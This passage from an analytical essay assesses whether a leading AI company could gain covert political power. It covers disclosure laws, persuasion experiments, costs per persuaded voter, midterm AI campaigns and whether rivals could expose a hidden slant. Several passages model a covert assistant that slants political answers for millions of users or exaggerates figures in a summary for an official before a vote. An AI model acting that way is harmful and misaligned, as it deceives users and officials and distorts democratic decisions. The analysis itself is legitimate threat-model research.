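|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice that people are talking to an AI | No | Chatbots | Accounts that hold conversations | Yes, unless obvious |
| EU label for AI text on public matters | Rarely | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Only if someone publishes it |
| EU political advertising rules | If paid | If paid | If paid | Unlikely |
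| California bot law | No | Bots, in elections | Bots, in elections | Unlikely |
| US state deepfake laws | Deepfakes only | Deepfakes only | Deepfakes only | No |

The rules are weakest for embedded advice, because a company can comply by telling users that they are talking to an AI, without revealing whose interests the assistant serves. Users usually know already that it is an AI, and the disclosure experiments suggest that learning the assistant's purpose would protect them more.

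The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 US campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October 2026, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The undisclosed videos were not necessarily illegal. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, and American political ads generally have to name who paid for them. The finding is therefore better evidence that viewers are not told about the use of AI than that the actors behind the ads are hiding.

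### Whether rival AIs would expose one another

A rival company might discover things that the law does not require a leading actor to disclose. The rival's AI could ask the leader's assistant thousands of political questions, check the answers against public documents and look for accounts that act together. If four rivals each had an independent 30% chance of finding a secret slant in a given year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 76%. If the leader were so far ahead that each rival's chance fell to 2%, the combined chance would fall to 8%.

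A rival would gain customers by showing that a popular assistant was biased. But companies that use similar methods may not want to draw attention to them. The two AI-funded networks in the midterms opposed each other's policies but ran their advertisements in much the same way. People would also distrust an accusation from a competitor, as they would any interested source, so the rival might have to persuade a journalist or regulator to check its evidence.

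Lack of access could be a bigger obstacle to exposing the actor than lack of motive. OpenAI caught the Chinese campaign against American data centres because its operators used ChatGPT, but a leading actor would use its own model. Rivals can question the public version of its assistant, but they cannot see what it tells a minister in private.

How much a lead protects the actor depends on what the rival has to check. A much weaker AI could have looked up the football match that Copilot invented. It could also compare a summary with the original document and notice a missing section. It would have more trouble judging an economic forecast that only the leading AI could make. The lead would also prevent effective checks if newsrooms and platforms used the leader's own AI to look for influence operations, or if the leader got its rivals shut down, as OpenBrain does in Kastner's scenario.

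A lead in AI gives a hidden actor less protection against being exposed by employees or public records. An employee can recognise a suspicious instruction without understanding how the model works, and Koltai used public filings to trace the money behind the midterm advertisements.

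## From changed opinions to political power

A leading actor that stays hidden still has to reach the people who matter (premise 3), and the opinions it changes have to become political power (premise 5). Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions about policies, such as rent control or defence spending. Votes for candidates affect political power more directly, and AI can change some votes too.

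### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. Over three rounds of messages, the chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

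The *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies published by *Nature*, puts the average shift at about 3 points on the preference scale and about 2 percentage points in vote choice. About 34% of the preference shift, or 1 point, remained after 41 days. If the shift in vote choice faded at the same rate, about 0.7 percentage points would be left. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. After six weeks, the chatbot may therefore have had little advantage over an ordinary advertisement.

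The effects were much larger in other votes. Before the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, a chatbot shifted vote choice by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had planned to vote for the other candidate. In Massachusetts, 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, and their support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. If so, a leading actor would have more influence over votes on a local tax or a little-known candidate than over a presidential race.

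People who trusted AI more changed their opinions more, but those with little trust in AI still changed theirs. This somewhat supports premise 2, although someone can distrust AI in general without suspecting the researchers who set up a particular chatbot. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments tested overt persuasion.

The researchers told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid affecting real votes, so they measured only what people said they would do. One referee doubted that 2 or 3 points would matter in an election full of competing messages. Lin and colleagues replied that chatbots like theirs could meaningfully influence results if a campaign used them on a large scale. But they conceded that getting voters to talk to a chatbot would be a major challenge, particularly those who supported the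 other side, who moved the most in the experiments.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le compared newer chatbots with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 people in total.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition | 20.3 | 13.5 |
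| The federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The figures are percentage-point shifts, measured in the August experiment, in the share of people who took the side argued for. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

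The November experiment gives some idea of how much persuasive advantage an AI company might gain from a lead over its competitors. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of people, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. Claude was clearly ahead of Grok, but its lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. Instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Across both issues, GPT-5 shifted 20.4% of people when simply told to persuade them, but 11.0% when told to use information to persuade them. The instruction to use information seemed to make Claude more persuasive.

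Everyone in these experiments had to watch the advertisement or talk to the chatbot, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. The results show that AI has become better at changing the minds of people who are paying attention, but the experiments didn't test whether it has become better at getting their attention.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with campaign videos. These figures depend heavily on how much of the persuasive effect remains outside a survey.

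In the survey, the video and the chatbot each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

The researchers assumed that 1% of an advertisement's effect survived, which reduces it from 5 percentage points to 0.05. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per view at 2024 election prices, so each persuaded voter costs $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect survived. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the AI. If each conversation has a 5% chance of persuading someone, each persuaded voter costs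 $74. Paying people $1 to chat reduced that cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

The same method gives very different answers under other assumptions:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

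The published comparison takes the video from the first row and the chatbot from the last. If we use the experts' median for the video, the video is much cheaper even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect. The chatbot should keep more of its effect than the video, because people who choose to talk to it are presumably paying attention. But the researchers noticed that people who came from Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid participants. If the chatbot were one and a half times as persuasive, as in the newer immigration result, its lowest price would fall only to about $32.

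Chen and colleagues disclose these assumptions and say they chose a conservative figure for the video. They also call each persuaded person a vote, although the survey asked about a tuition policy. Someone who changes their mind about tuition may still vote for the same party.

It is also hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, but only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A video that people cannot skip plays for everyone waiting for the next clip, though many will look away.

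### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, according to Tadepalli, and about 90% of the money came from the Republican side. Republicans did badly, and campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective.

Some campaigns also used AI to hold text conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign that Tadepalli mentions, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

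Other campaigns had similar trouble getting replies. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a chatbot that supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate for the state's highest court. It texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied.

In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives a higher reply rate of 5% to 10%. But he also says the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times. He has a product to sell, so the lower figure is a safer guide to how many conversations a given number of texts will produce.

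AI might make political texting worse for everyone. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and could not tell who sent them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Even a leading actor with better arguments would be sending them to people who delete political texts unread.

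The AI industry's opponents can also buy this technology, which makes it harder for the industry to keep a persuasive advantage to itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who wanted to block new data centres that lacked local support. Parsi was "pretty against AI" but still used chatbots to text voters, a decision he called probably the most complicated of his campaign. A critic of the industry may therefore depend on an AI company to speak to voters, although there is no sign that any company has exploited such dependence.

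### Whether laboratory results have carried over

Tadepalli concludes that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, the AI can write long messages, and people trust it by default, all advantages that a canvasser at the door lacks. Linch reaches a similar but more tentative view. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is hardest.

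Their claim about attention is well supported, since around 99 in 100 people ignored the invitations from Wisconsin and Meta. The evidence on existing views is more mixed. Lin and colleagues found larger shifts among a candidate's opponents than among supporters, though supporters' views could not shift as far. The small effect they found in the US presidential race fits Simon's argument better.

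The $187 million is weaker evidence. AI may make an advertisement cheaper to produce, but viewers still cannot ask it questions, and a short video has no time for the dozens of claims that an AI can make in a long conversation. We can therefore learn little about chatbots from disappointing AI advertisements, and even less about an assistant that people already use.

The election results are even weaker evidence. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But we can't observe how the election would have gone without AI advertisements. If they gave Republicans one extra point, polls would otherwise have underestimated Democrats by about five. The polls would also already reflect any persuasion that happened before they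 were taken.

The same reasoning would make AI look powerful in Wisconsin, where Taylor won by 20 points. But America Votes, a group that coordinates progressive campaigns, says its coalition in that race also knocked on more than 90,000 doors, made over 220,000 phone calls, and sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. The result doesn't show how much the chatbot added, if anything.

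Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases in which AI controls a platform and manipulates the platform's recommendations. That is reasonable for checking whether the experiments predict real persuasion, but the argument therefore does not cover some of a leading actor's best options, because an actor that owns a feed or an assistant can influence people without getting them to answer a text.

### Reaching 10 million people

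Suppose a campaign texts 10 million voters. If 1.7% reply, it has 170,000 conversations. If 15% of those people stay engaged, 25,500 hear the full argument. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive AI conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points. At that rate, the campaign would change about 5,400 people's answers.

The covert chatbot in the same experiment moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. If an assistant that covertly argued for one side had the same effect on 10 million users, that would be about 100,000 people.

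| Method, for 10 million people | People who receive it | Shift in percentage points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot texts | 25,500 | 21 | 5,400 |
| Chatbot texts, if everyone who replies is affected | 170,000 | 21 | 35,700 |
| Video advertisement, 1% of survey effect | 10 million | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Video advertisement, 14% of survey effect | 10 million | 0.7 | 70,000 |
| Covert assistant | 10 million | 1 | 100,000 |
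| Covert assistant, if only opponents can be won over | 5 million | 1 | 50,000 |

The covert assistant changes many answers because it reaches many people, even though it persuades each of them only weakly. It would match the chatbot texts even if its true effect were only a twentieth of the estimate. The comparison with video advertising is much less alarming, because by the experts' median estimate, anyone with $500,000 could show 10 million people a video and change a similar number of answers without owning an assistant or deceiving anyone.

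The 100,000 figure depends most on the 1-point effect being real and not due to chance. The effect also has to last until people vote, and all 10 million have to use the assistant about as much as the participants did. An actor that wanted to defeat the data-centre tax could win over only people who did not already oppose the tax, which might be 5 million of the 10 million.

The estimate for chatbot texts is also uncertain. It assumes that people who answer a campaign text are as persuadable as paid participants, and that those who leave the conversation early do not change their opinions at all. The 21-point change was measured soon after the conversation, and much of it would fade. The video figures already account for five weeks of fading, and they concern a different policy.

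This calculation also shows why the midterms cannot settle the dispute. The 5,400 people are about 0.05% of those who received texts. Detecting an average effect that small by comparing voters who did and did not get texts would require roughly 14 million people in each group. The election result would look the same whether the laboratory effect had carried over fully or disappeared. A better test would randomly assign the people who reply to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot and survey both groups later.

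### How soon each route can work

An election has a fixed date, and changes in opinion fade, so an actor needs its influence to take effect shortly before people vote. Some routes to influence can start much later than others.

| Route | What takes time | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed message | Buying advertising or contact lists | Days to weeks |
| Human intermediary | Finding people and winning them over | Days for a paid post, months for a lasting relationship |
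| Astroturfing | Building accounts with a believable history | Days for letters, months or years for personas |
| Embedded advice to the public | Waiting for users to raise the topic | A day to change the assistant, weeks to affect users |
| Embedded advice to an official | Waiting for the official to ask | Minutes, if the official already relies on the tool |

The Wisconsin campaign was openly partisan, but it shows how quickly AI messaging can begin. One of its organisers had the idea less than two months before the election, after seeing that most residents did not know whom to support. An actor that did not disclose its name could probably use the same technology just as quickly.

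Personas take longer to prepare than fake letters. An actor that wants two-year-old accounts for an election has to start before it knows who the candidates will be. It also risks discovery during those two years while getting little in return. Fake letters need no history, so they suit a consultation that closes next week.

The time it takes to work through intermediaries varies just as much. A marketing firm can have creators post within days, but followers in the 2024 creator experiment watched the creators' content for months. A mayor or union official may also need time to consult others before taking a position.

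Advice to officials can affect decisions almost immediately. Suppose the council votes on the data-centre tax on Thursday evening, and an aide asks an assistant for a one-page summary that morning. If the summary exaggerates the job losses, it can affect the vote. The effect only has to last until then, and a journalist who finds the mistake on Friday is too late. Getting officials to rely on the assistant takes longer, but the maker of a popular assistant may already have done this by selling a useful product.

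This speed matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. The council could reconsider the tax next year, but it would struggle to undo a 20-year agreement that exempted the company from local taxes.

### Why one issue is not a government

Suppose the covert assistant turns 100,000 people against the data-centre tax. Most of them will still vote based on other things, such as prices, schools or which party they usually support. If one in twenty cares enough about the tax to vote differently, the actor gains 5,000 votes. Spread evenly over 100 districts, that is 50 votes in each, which would change the result only in a very close race.

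The actor could do better by concentrating on close districts, but it would then have fewer users to influence. Elected representatives can also break a promise, lose a vote in the legislature or pass a law that a court then blocks. And opponents can respond, perhaps with their own AI.

Controlling a government means getting one's way on many subjects, including ones that others will fight hard over. An actor with an 80% chance of winning each of ten independent decisions would have only an 11% chance of winning all ten. A company that defeated a tax would have more money, but it would not command the police, appoint judges or set the date of the next election.

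An actor that only wants to avoid interference needs much less influence. It can benefit from defeating a single tax or delaying a safety law, and blocking a change is often easier than making one because a bill can fail at any of several stages. Premise 5 is therefore much more plausible if "political power" means the ability to block a few policies than if it means running the country.

Some single decisions also affect who will hold power later. For example, a vote against letting outsiders inspect AI models could make every later kind of hidden influence harder to detect. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive gains a great deal from one decision to combine the country's AI computing power in a single project. If each win makes the next one easier, it is also harder to defend the critic's guess that subtle manipulation could raise a would-be dictator's odds at most tenfold.

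Early wins can also make later ones harder. If a company defeated an inspection law, legislators, journalists and rival companies would have a reason to look more closely at how it won.
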